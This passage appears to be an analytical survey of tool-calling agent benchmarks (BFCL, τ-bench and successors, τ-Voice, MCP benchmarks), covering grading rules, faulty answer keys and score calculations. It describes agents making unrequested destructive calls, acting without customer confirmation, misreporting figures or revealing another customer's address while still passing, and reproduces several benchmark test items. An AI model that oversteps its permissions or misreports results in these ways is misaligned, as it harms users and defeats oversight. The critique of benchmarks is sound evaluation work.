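- Every result that the reference calls produced in that turn must appear among the results the model has obtained so far.

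A turn also fails if the reference answer includes a call and the model makes none. One failed turn fails the whole conversation, so a low error rate per turn can produce a much higher one per conversation.

The condition on results also covers calls that only return information. Converting gallons to litres doesn't change the car, but the figure in litres has to appear among the results of the model's calls. A model that does the conversion itself therefore fails, even if it gives the right answer. The grader doesn't check what the model tells the user, so a model that makes the call passes even if it then misreports the figure.

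BFCL can still detect that a model has misused a result if the mistake affects a later call. For example, if the tyre pressure is low and the model misreads it, the model won't look for a repair shop, so a required result will be missing. BFCL therefore tests more than isolated calls, but the model only has to compare one number with a threshold that the user supplied, which is a simpler task than weighing one source against another.

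State comparison also requires exact wording. In one conversation, a model failed because it wrote "32.0 PSI" where the key had "32 PSI". Some of the keys are wrong. Liu and Han confirmed 31 faulty items among the 800, including one where the key gives a priority of 4 instead of 5. They also cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL V4, in which graders and people disagreed on 18.5% of verdicts.

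The grading is lenient in other ways. Kovalenko and Redchych found that extra calls aren't penalized as long as the final state is correct, so a model can delete a file, recreate it and still pass. One advantage is that a model gets credit if it makes a mistake and fixes it within the turn. Agarwal and colleagues graded individual turns of these conversations and found that 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included at least one failed call. These shares would probably be lower in normal use, because their set-up made nearly all the models keep calling functions until they reached the limit of 21.

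Kovalenko and Redchych re-graded the runs of 11 open models, penalising waste and unrequested destructive calls. The latter are calls beyond the reference that delete data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), but the leading model lost 14.5 percentage points to such calls. The definition is broad, because a function counted as destructive if any one of four annotators thought so, and the list includes pressing a car's brake pedal. Still, the official score ignores these calls, and a developer whose agent can send money would want to know about them.

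### The missing-information variants

Each of the 200 base conversations also has three harder variants, which brings the total to 800 items:

- In the missing-function variant, the model lacks a function that it needs in one turn, and gets it in a later turn.
- In the missing-parameter variant, the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as which stock to buy, and supplies it in the next message.
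- In the long-context variant, the task is the same but the simulated services contain a lot of irrelevant material, such as filler files.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the missing-parameter variant as a test of whether the model asks for clarification when it can't infer a detail, instead of assuming one. In principle this is a better abstention test than the irrelevance items, because the model has to notice partway through a task what is missing.

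However, the grader skips the turn in which the information is missing, because the reference contains no call to compare with the model's output. Liu and Han traced this through the project's code history. The team added a check for unwanted calls on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later, explaining that the benchmark would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information.

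Liu and Han follow one item through ten models. The user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock, then names Apple (ticker symbol AAPL) in the next message. GPT-5.4 asked which stock, placed the order once the user answered, and passed. Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed AAPL and bought the shares straight away, which left it nothing to do in the next turn, so it failed for making no call there. Liu and Han then told GPT-5.4 not to ask questions. It guessed "PROM", the simulator rejected the symbol, and the item passed because nothing had changed. These verdicts did not depend on whether the model should have guessed.

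The scripted user can't answer questions either. If the reference makes a call in a turn and the model instead asks for confirmation, for example before paying or deleting something, the model fails the item. In the base conversations, 322 of the 734 reference turns include at least one call that Kovalenko and Redchych class as destructive, and none of those turns includes a request for confirmation first.

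To measure the decision that the grader skips, Liu and Han paired each of these items with its base version. The model sees the same request twice, once with everything it needs and once with something missing. It should make a call that changes something in the first case and hold back in the second. Always acting and always holding back both score 50%. After removing faulty pairs and those that involve only a lookup, they had 223 pairs and results for seven models, three of which are shown here:

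| Model | Official score on the incomplete items | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when something is missing | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |

GPT-5.4 came first on the decision that these items were built to test, but sixth of seven on the official score. Its lead on the decision is small, with a margin of error of more than 3 points either way, so the table is weak evidence that it makes the best decisions. The table is better evidence that the official score measures something other than the decision, since Qwen3.6-27B scored 26 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the official score but slightly lower on the decision.

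Liu and Han's experiment with prompts supports this. They added a short instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions or refuse. Its official score rose by 13.5 and 16.0 points on the two missing-information variants, and by 23.5 points on the matching base conversations. Its decision accuracy changed by 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. About 55% of the conversations that went from fail to pass had originally failed because the model asked a question, got the information and then stopped making calls in a later turn. Stopping halfway is a real failure, but the gain came from finishing more of the conversation, not from judging better when to ask. When they told another model, gemma-4-31B-it, to ask before guessing, its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its official score did not rise significantly on any of the four variants.

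### Web search, memory and format

Patil and colleagues announced V4 on 17 July 2025 as a test of function calling in realistic agent settings. For web search, the model gets a search engine and a question that takes several lookups. One version shows short extracts from the pages alongside the search results. The other leaves them out, so the model has to open pages to read any of their content. The answer key is a short text with accepted variants, such as "7" and "seven". Only the final answer has to match, so the model can use any sequence of searches to reach it.

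These tests bring back ToolBench's dependence on live services. The searches run through SerpAPI, a commercial service, and according to EvalScope, a web search score can be zero if the user runs out of credits. The web also changes. Many questions specify a date, but one asks for the current mayor of the city where the studio behind 2024's Game of the Year is based. The expected answer is Yuriko Koike, the governor of Tokyo, which will be wrong once someone else takes office.

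For memory, the model first reads material that it can save by calling functions, and later has to answer questions from what it saved. BFCL repeats this with three kinds of storage: entries filed under a key, a store that the model searches by meaning, and a running summary. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) used 131 of the questions as an 85% sample, which implies about 155 in total. Memory scores are low, ranging from 19.4% to 55.7% across the twelve models in LLM Reference's record. The score doesn't show whether a model that answered wrongly never saved the fact or failed to find it again.

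Format sensitivity measures how much a model's accuracy changes when the instructions ask for the same calls in a different format. It has no weight in the overall score and isn't among EvalScope's 22 categories. But formatting can matter a lot. Liu and Han cite a 2026 paper by Wang in which one model's result on BFCL V4 rose from 0.00 to 0.96 when Wang changed only the adapter between the model and the benchmark. A low score can therefore reflect the software around the model more than the model itself.

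### Is a chain of searches synthesis?

The first item in the web search set asks who was, according to Forbes, the richest billionaire in April 2025 from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It takes three steps:

| Step | Question | Recorded answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What is the most expensive tea in the world? | Da Hong Pao |
| 2 | Which country produces it? | China |
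| 3 | Who is the richest billionaire in China? | Zhong Shanshan |

In a public copy of the dataset, the accepted final answer is Zhang Yiming, not Zhong Shanshan. Perhaps someone updated the answer after the ranking changed but forgot to update the last step. A model that reproduced all three recorded steps would fail.

The question needs several sources, and no single page is likely to mention both the tea and the billionaire. But the model combines information only in a loose sense, because each lookup just determines what to search for next. Once the model knows that the country is China, the Forbes ranking contains the whole answer and the page about tea is no longer needed. This is like looking up a customer's number and passing it to a refund function, except that the model has to work out the steps itself and find the relevant passage on each page.

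Multi-source synthesis also involves comparing and reconciling sources, but the question largely removes that need by naming Forbes and April 2025. Without those details, a model might find two rankings that disagree, or two dates with different leaders, and have to decide which to believe. The recorded answers contain such a disagreement, yet the benchmark treats one name as correct and gives no credit for noticing the conflict. Sources can still disagree by accident on any of these questions, and a model that handles this well will presumably score higher, but the score doesn't show how often that happened.

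Because BFCL matches only the final answer, a model can also pass despite a mistake in an earlier step. If it wrongly decides that some other Chinese tea is the most expensive, it still arrives at China and can pass.

Du and colleagues made their claim about BFCL in October 2025, three months after V4 came out. The part about single-tool correctness was already out of date, because the web search and memory tests grade the final answer, and V3 grades its conversations on state and results. The part about synthesis is more accurate, because the search questions require chains of lookups.

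### How the overall score adds up

EvalScope gives the formula for V4:

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance

"Agentic" is the mean of web search and memory, so each of those counts for 20%. "Non-live" means the team's own single-turn tests. For GPT-5.2, LLM Reference's record of the April 2026 board gives 75.50 for web search, 45.81 for memory, 28.12 for multi-turn, 70.39 for live, 81.85 for non-live and 79.42 for irrelevance. The calculation is:

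- agentic: 0.4 × (75.50 + 45.81) / 2 = 24.26
- multi-turn: 0.3 × 28.12 = 8.44
- live, non-live and irrelevance: 0.1 × (70.39 + 81.85 + 79.42) = 23.17

These add up to about 55.9. The same calculation for GLM-4.6, an open model, gives about 72.4. Both agree with the recorded totals to within 0.01, which is some reassurance that LLM Reference copied the sub-scores correctly. The last column shows how much each part contributes to the gap between the two models:

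| Part | Weight | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.6 | Points of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 20% | 75.50 | 77.50 | 0.40 |
| Memory | 20% | 45.81 | 55.70 | 1.98 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 28.12 | 68.00 | 11.96 |
| Live | 10% | 70.39 | 80.90 | 1.05 |
| Non-live | 10% | 81.85 | 87.56 | 0.57 |
| Irrelevance | 10% | 79.42 | 84.96 | 0.55 |
| Overall | 100% | 55.87 | 72.38 | 16.51 |

Multi-turn tasks account for 12 of the 16.5 points. The two models are nearly equal on web search, the part closest to what Du and colleagues care about.

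The multi-turn gap may partly reflect how the models were prompted and run, not only their ability. Adding one instruction raised the scores of GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, by 13.5 to 23.5 points on three of the four multi-turn variants. If GPT-5.2 responded similarly across all four, its overall score would rise by roughly 4 to 7 points. That would still leave most of the gap, and nobody seems to have tried it with GPT-5.2. The board also lists GLM-4.6 in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it acts, but lists no such mode for GPT-5.2.

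The weights have little to do with how many tests each part contains. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) counts 4,441 prompts in the single-turn and multi-turn parts together. The multi-turn part has 800 of these, so about 3,640 single-turn prompts determine 30% of the score, while about 155 memory questions determine 20%. The 800 multi-turn items are variants of 200 scenarios, so a model that can't handle one scenario can lose points for it four times.

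Leaving a part out also changes the result. *ImproveAnyTask* points out that a model can score at most 80% if its developer skips web search and counts it as zero. The paper therefore rescales the other weights, which would give GPT-5.2 51.0% and GLM-4.6 71.1%, widening the gap to 20 points.

The BFCL leaderboard was still dated 12 April when LLM Reference last checked it on 26 October 2026, so newer results mostly come from developers testing their own models. LLM Reference lists these results separately because the test conditions vary. For example, one developer left out three live tests, and another ran its model inside Claude Code, a program for coding agents.

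These newer results include a score of 56.5% for Nanbeige4.1-3B, a model with only about 3 billion parameters, slightly above GPT-5.2's 55.9%. The April board helps explain how such a small model can score this high. On that board, an earlier Nanbeige model of the same size scored 51.4% overall, with 21.5% on web search and 51.1% on multi-turn. Compared with GPT-5.2, the earlier model lost 10.8 points of the overall score on web search and regained 6.9 on multi-turn. The two models' overall scores were close, even though GPT-5.2 answered more than three times as many search questions correctly.

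## τ-bench: customer service graded by the final database

BFCL's conversations follow a fixed script, so a model that asks a question never gets a real answer. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and can reply to any question from the agent (a language model together with the functions it can call). Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, to test whether an agent can get information from a person over several messages and follow a company's rules even when the person wants something else. They thought earlier benchmarks left out both of these abilities.

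### A policy, a database and a customer with a script

The original benchmark has two domains:

| | Retail | Airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Database | 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Functions that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other functions | 8 | 7 |

The agent's instructions contain a policy document a few pages long. In retail, for example, the agent must check who the customer is before doing anything else, can cancel only pending orders, and can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. In both domains it must list the details of any change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it.

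The functions enforce some of these rules. The exchange function returns an error if the order hasn't arrived, or if the customer's gift card can't cover the difference in price. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. When it books a flight, it has to work out how many bags to charge for from the customer's membership tier and cabin class. The booking function doesn't check that number, so a call can break the policy without returning an error.

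GPT-4 played the customer in the original experiments. The customer follows a script, hidden from the agent, that gives the customer's identity, wishes, preferences and sometimes mood. The customer sees only the agent's messages, not its API calls or their results. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop marker or the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions.

Each script must lead to one correct outcome, because the grader compares the final database with a single answer key. If a script didn't specify the payment method, the customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and one of the two runs would fail. To find gaps like this, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved.

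### A flight change that the policy forbids

In one airline task, the scripted customer, Mia Li, asks to change the destination of her most recent reservation from Los Angeles to San Francisco, keeping the same date. If that isn't possible, she wants the agent to cancel it and book a new one. The policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024.

1. The agent calls `get_reservation_details` and learns that Mia has a basic economy ticket, booked at 6 p.m. the day before.
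2. The policy says that nobody can change the flights on a basic economy ticket. A more expensive ticket wouldn't have helped, because the policy doesn't allow a change of destination on any reservation.
3. The policy does allow customers to cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking it. Mia's is 21 hours old.
4. The agent tells Mia that it can't change the flight, and offers to cancel the reservation and book a new one. She tells it to go ahead with the cancellation.
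5. The agent calls `cancel_reservation`.

The published example stops there, but the script implies that the agent should then book the flight to San Francisco. If the answer key contains both the cancellation and the new booking, the grader would treat four possible runs like this:

| What the agent does | Grade | Does it follow the policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the flight, as Mia first asked | fail | no |
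| Refuses the change and offers nothing else | fail | yes, but Mia doesn't get what she could have had |
| Cancels and rebooks without waiting for a yes | pass | no |
| Cancels and rebooks after a yes | pass | yes |

The first run is the most useful for comparing τ-bench with call-level tests. According to the policy, the function for changing flights doesn't check the rules, so the forbidden call would have worked. Its function name and arguments would also have been valid, and the customer had asked for exactly that change. AST matching could mark this call wrong only if someone had already worked out from the policy that the answer key should contain a different call.

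### The database and the replies

A run passes if it meets two conditions, which Yao and colleagues write as a product of two scores that are each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the answer key's changes produce. The agent can look up anything along the way. The second score is 1 if the agent's messages contain, as exact text, every piece of information that the answer key requires. Some tasks don't require any.

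A retail task shows why the second condition is necessary. Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. The policy allows a return or an exchange, but not both, so she wants whichever saves her more money and asks to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The agent passes if the return is the only change it makes to the database and its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

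In this task, the agent has to look up the prices of the alternatives, add up the savings, compare the total with the refund and act on the comparison. If it did every lookup correctly but got the comparison wrong, it would make the wrong change and fail. Du, Zhang and colleagues describe τ-bench as a test of isolated tool calls, but this task requires the agent to combine and compare several results, if only on a small scale. The agent doesn't have to reconcile conflicting results, because all the prices come from one database that lists a single price for each product.

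### What the first models got wrong

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, passed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20.0% and 10.8%.

The τ-bench paper also tested both models without the policy document. In retail, GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 percentage points, because the shop's rules are close to common sense. In the airline domain, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. (The 33.2% differs slightly from the main result, and the paper doesn't explain why.) GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 1.2 points in the airline domain, so it was probably making little use of the rules even when it had them. A good retail score is therefore weaker evidence that a model follows rules than a good airline score is.

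Yao and colleagues also read through 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o. Four failed because of a mistake or ambiguity in the customer's script, which they then fixed. They sorted the other 36 by type:

| Type of failure | Share of the 36 |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong argument in a call, or wrong or missing information for the customer | 55% |
| Wrong kind of action, usually because of a misunderstood rule | 25% |
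| Only part of the request completed | 19% |

One agent exchanged a single item when the customer wanted to exchange two. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the second item could no longer be exchanged. Another customer wanted to correct a wrong address in all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one. Call-level scoring would mark most of the calls in these runs correct. In other runs, the agent quoted a wrong price, which changed the customer's choice. The agent's final call would still match the customer's latest request, so a grader that checked only that call would miss the error.

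### Succeeding every time: pass^k

An agent that handles a request well once may fail when the customer phrases it differently. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

To estimate it, the researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

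C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 4 attempts, the estimates are:

| k | Choices with only successes, C(3,k) | All choices, C(4,k) | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

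Raising 0.75 to the power k would be simpler and would give 0.56 for k = 2, but estimates made this way are too high on average because the method can, in effect, count the same successful attempt more than once.

Coding benchmarks often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example pass@2 is already 1, since any two attempts include a success. Pass@k makes sense when a programmer can run tests and keep the version that works, but less sense for an airline, because a customer can't have a cancellation attempted four times and keep the best result.

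Pass^k usually falls much more slowly as k grows than it would if every task were equally difficult. On an early leaderboard for the airline tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a pass^1 of 0.460 and a pass^4 of 0.225. If it had the same 46% chance on every task, its pass^4 would be 0.46^4, or about 0.045. The real figure is about five times as high because the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and solves each of the others a third of the time would have a pass^1 of about 0.47 and a pass^4 of about 0.21, nearly all of it from the easy fifth. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its pass^4 would equal its pass^1.

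An agent's pass^4 depends partly on how its failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass^1 of 0.5 and a pass^4 of 0.5. Another that solves every task half of the time has the same pass^1, but its pass^4 is about 0.06. Both fail equally many customers, but the first is more useful to a company, which can learn which requests to send to a person.

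### When the customer also has to act

In the retail and airline domains, the customer can only talk. In technical support, the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) therefore gave the simulated customer functions to call as well, and added a telecom domain to the two older ones.

The agent has 13 functions for the phone company's records, such as one that enables roaming on a customer's line. The customer has 30 functions for a simulated phone, such as ones that check the status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent can't look at the phone, so if mobile data isn't working, it has to ask the customer what the phone shows, work out the cause, and explain what to do.

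Barres and colleagues generated the tasks from small building blocks, each with three parts. For a phone stuck in airplane mode, they would be:

- a function that creates the problem: `set_airplane_mode(True)`
- a function that solves it: `toggle_airplane_mode()`
- a check that it is solved: `assert_service_status("connected")`

A program combined these blocks into 2,285 tasks, and the researchers kept a balanced sample of 114. The program also confirmed that each task's solution works and that the task isn't solved until every step is complete. This should prevent many of the mistakes people make when writing answer keys by hand. The telecom grade depends only on the checks at the end, while the older domains require the whole database to match. A telecom agent might therefore fix the data connection, change some other setting unnecessarily and still pass.

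GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in the retail domain and 56% in airline, but only 34% in telecom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% in telecom and o4-mini scored 42%. Scores fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

The researchers reran the telecom tasks without a customer to see how much of the difficulty came from working through another person. The agent got a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher this way and o4-mini 25 points higher. Barres and colleagues attribute the gap to communication and coordination. These probably explain most of it, but the summary also contained the criteria for success, which the agent otherwise has to find out by asking, so part of the gap may come from having a clearer task.

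By these figures, GPT-4.1 still failed almost half of the tasks when it worked alone with full control of the phone, and longer tasks remained much harder than shorter ones.

### How reliable is the simulated customer?

A simulated customer can make mistakes too, and these are counted against the agent. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They separated harmless errors from critical ones, which make the task impossible for any agent. Asking for the opposite of what the customer's script says would be a critical error.

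| Domain | Conversations | All errors | Critical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If these rates are typical, a perfect agent would have scored about 87% on the airline tasks. The effect on pass^4 could be much larger, because a single critical error by the simulated customer in four attempts is enough to fail the task. If these errors were spread evenly over the tasks, the perfect agent's pass^4 would be 0.87 to the fourth power, or 57%. They probably cluster in tasks with confusing scripts, which would make the effect smaller. Either way, some of the inconsistency attributed to agents in 2025 came from the simulated customers.

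The telecom customer does better because it has fewer chances to make things up. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer calls a function and reports the result. In the older domains, it can draw only on its script and the conversation so far.

The customer's personality can also affect scores, even though it has nothing to do with the problem. Some telecom scripts describe an office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and others a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian. Surprisingly, they did no better with customers who had no described personality than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse.

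### Rules that the agent has to find first

Barres dates the release of τ³-bench to 18 March 2026. It adds a banking domain and voice tests, and corrects some of the older tasks, many of them after an audit by Amazon. The banking domain, whose design Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe in *τ-Knowledge*, is the most important addition for the question of synthesis.

In the older domains, the agent gets the whole policy at the start. A real bank has far too many rules and products for that, so the banking agent has to search 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The documents cover products such as savings accounts and credit cards, as well as internal procedures for things like disputes and lost cards. On average, each of the 97 tasks needs information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 calls, with a maximum of 33 calls.

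The agent also has to find most of its functions in the documents. It starts with 14, and another 51 appear only in the articles. To use one of these, it has to find the article, read the function's name and arguments, and pass them to a general function called `call_discoverable_tool`. This is a form of tool retrieval, but the agent usually has to find the rule for using the function at the same time. If it never finds the right article, it can't make the change, so a failed search shows up in the final database.

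Shi and colleagues used language models to write a structured list of products and their features, then turn it into articles. People wrote the tasks with help from a model and listed the documents each task requires. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks then checked that the listed documents were enough to solve each task.

The researchers tested several ways of searching, including BM25 keyword search and a terminal in which the agent can explore the documents as files. They also tested the models with the required documents already in the prompt, so that they didn't have to search at all. The table gives pass^1 for some of these runs:

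| Model | Required documents supplied | Keyword search | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.7% | 17.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% | 20.6% |

Having to search for documents clearly lowers these models' success rate a lot, but even the best of them failed 60% of the tasks when given the right documents. The length of the documents is unlikely to be the reason, since 18.6 documents of average size come to only about 5,000 tokens. The models had trouble applying the rules, or carrying out a long series of actions without a mistake. The length of the series can cause many failures by itself, since an agent with a 90% chance of getting each call right would complete a series of 9.5 calls only about 37% of the time.

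The two skills are also not perfectly correlated. Claude 4.5 Opus did best when given the documents, but GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did slightly better when the models had to find them. GPT-5.2 searched about twice as often, 18.5 times per task compared with Claude's 8.7.

Two other tests help rule out shortcuts. Without any documents, the models passed only about 2% of the tasks on average. The score isn't zero because two of the 97 tasks check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when there is no information. With all 698 documents in the prompt, the models still had to work out which parts mattered, and the best score was about 12%, lower than the same models scored with any of the search methods.

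### Which mistakes the banking tasks catch

Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed runs, and grouped the explanations. Four groups account for a little under half of the failures:

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inefficient search and unjustified assumptions | 23% | A customer asks which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent only considers credit cards. |
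| Products that depend on each other | 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus, although another account pays more without one. |
| Actions in the wrong order | 5% | The agent files a dispute and then requests a higher credit limit, which the bank refuses during a dispute. |
| Too much trust in the customer | 4% | A customer says that the bank has approved a dispute, and the agent pays out without checking. |

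The savings account task is the clearest case of synthesis in any of the benchmarks so far. The customer wants the highest interest rate that meets certain conditions, and is willing to open other accounts to get it. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a particular credit card, while others describe accounts whose basic rate is higher by more than the bonus. No single document identifies the best combination, so the agent has to collect the rates, add the bonuses and compare the totals. If it gets this wrong, it opens the wrong account and fails the task.

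Du, Zhang and colleagues made their claim about single tools before the banking domain existed, and it doesn't fit that domain. The banking tasks give an agent real opportunities to fail even when every document it retrieves is relevant and every call it makes is valid.

The banking tasks are still easier than research in one respect, because the documents shouldn't contradict each other. The researchers generated the documents from one consistent list and describe this as an advantage, since contradictions would make the answer key unreliable. A customer's claim sometimes conflicts with the bank's records, but the policy specifies which to believe, and the agent only has to remember to check. Two equally credible documents with different interest rates would be a harder test, but it isn't clear what the correct final database would be.

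The simulated customers also seem to have improved. GPT-5.2 played the customer in these runs, and annotators found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

### The same tasks over the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that speak and listen at the same time. According to Sierra's article *τ-voice*, the benchmark reuses 278 of the retail, airline and telecom tasks, with the same functions, policies and grader. A text model writes the caller's lines, and speech software reads them out in a range of accents. The simulator then adds background noise and phone-line distortion. It also decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt.

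Since only the channel changes, the difference between voice and text scores shows how much performance an agent loses by having to listen and talk. *τ³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the whole update, reports that the first voice agents passed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and no interruptions, and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. In text, GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, passed about 54%, and the best reasoning models passed about 85%.

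Agents had the most trouble checking the caller's identity. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it writes a valid call with the wrong value, the lookup fails, and the agent can't continue until it gets the spelling right. BFCL and ToolBench can't detect this weakness, because they supply every name as text.

The best score for voice agents under realistic conditions rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model from April 2026. Most of that gain came with the xAI model, which reasons during the call. Sierra cautions that the tests are only in English and use software-generated accents, so scores with real callers could differ.

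### From 34% to 99%

Scores in the older domains are now close to the maximum. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the banking results, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks at the first attempt. Telecom scores are even higher on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models. In November 2026, the page listed JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. If the firm uses the standard 114 tasks, a model scoring 99.1% fails about one. In the original paper, GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks.

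Scores this high would hardly be possible if the simulated customer made 6% of the conversations unwinnable. Either the simulated customers in these runs were more reliable, or the original check of 50 conversations overestimated that rate.

Two of the top three models are "Flash" models, a label that developers usually give to their smaller and faster versions. It would be surprising if these were really among the three best agents for technical support. Once most models pass nearly everything, their order depends on a few runs. Training may also affect the order, since the tasks are public and Barres and colleagues mention a project that in early 2025 was already generating conversations to train models for τ-bench.

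In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with banking in the index that it uses to rank models, because the banking tasks are harder and separate the leading models better. Banking scores have also risen a lot since March:

| Source | Best model | Pass^1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% |
| Sierra's leaderboard, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 37.4% |
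| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |

These figures are not fully comparable. Each run in the original paper had one search method, but for the second row Sierra let each model choose among keyword search, search by meaning and a terminal. Better search tools may explain some of the rise, but it seems unlikely that they explain a doubling.

On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, Grok 4.6 is second at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 is third at 50.5%. The benchmark has 97 tasks, and the gap between first and third place is less than one task is worth, so the top three models are effectively tied.

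Consistency has improved less than Sierra's summary suggests. Sierra reports that pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%, but the best pass^4 in the original paper was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 with a different search method. Measured from that score, pass^4 rose by about half. Better searching seems to have contributed to the gains. GPT-5.5 makes 9.1 searches per task, less than half as many as GPT-5.2, but its queries are more precise. The strongest agents also search again when the customer brings up something new, while weaker ones tend to search once at the start and rely on what they found.

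Artificial Analysis kept Banking in its index only briefly, replacing it in September 2026 with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks across a wider range of business software. It said that round of changes was meant to bring the index closer to real work, prevent gaming and reduce saturation. Version 5.0.1 of the index doesn't include any version of τ-bench.

### What leaves no trace in the database

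Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee a good conversation. An agent can break the policy by issuing a refund without asking for confirmation, and the final database will look the same as if it had asked. Confirmation is meant to catch cases where the agent has misunderstood the customer. An agent that never asks will still pass whenever it guesses right, so a company relying on its score would discover the omission only when the agent guessed wrong.

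A check of the final database misses lookups and most of what the agent tells the customer. The retail policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and to refuse requests about anyone else's account. If an agent skipped verification and read out another customer's address, the grader would not detect it, because reading an address doesn't change the database. An agent could also pass after promising a refund by tomorrow when the policy says five to seven business days.

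The required pieces of information cover only a small part of this gap, because the grader only checks that the text appears. In Mei Davis's task, suppose the agent correctly returns the water bottle but writes in its summary that the return saved her $41.64 and the exchange would have saved $54.04. Both numbers appear, so the agent passes, and Mei is left thinking she made the wrong choice. If a task consists only of a question, the text match is the only test. When the policy forbids everything the customer wants and no information is required, even an agent that does nothing can pass.

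The final database also doesn't show how long the customer waited. In the banking tests, GPT-5.2 with a terminal and Claude 4.5 Opus had nearly the same pass^1, but Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long to finish a task.

An LLM judge could check the conversation for some of these problems, which Yao and colleagues suggested in 2024 as a possible addition. τ²-bench can include conditions in plain language, such as whether the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem, but the telecom tasks don't use them. The banking tasks are also mostly graded without a judge. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, grading is fully deterministic for all but one of the 97 tasks.

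## MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench: choosing among many servers

One team wrote all the functions in a τ-bench domain to work together. An agent in a real company is more likely to use tools from many teams that didn't coordinate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, makes it easier to combine such tools. Any developer can write an MCP server, a program that offers a set of related tools, and any model that supports the standard can use it. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 10,000 servers.

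Nobody coordinates these servers, so their tools overlap. The 36 servers in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) include at least three for web search, two for weather, two for maps and several that run code. The tool descriptions are also uneven. In one of Mo and colleagues' examples, an agent needed to convert a YouTube video to MP3. A suitable tool existed, but it was described as extracting audio tracks, and the tool search missed it.

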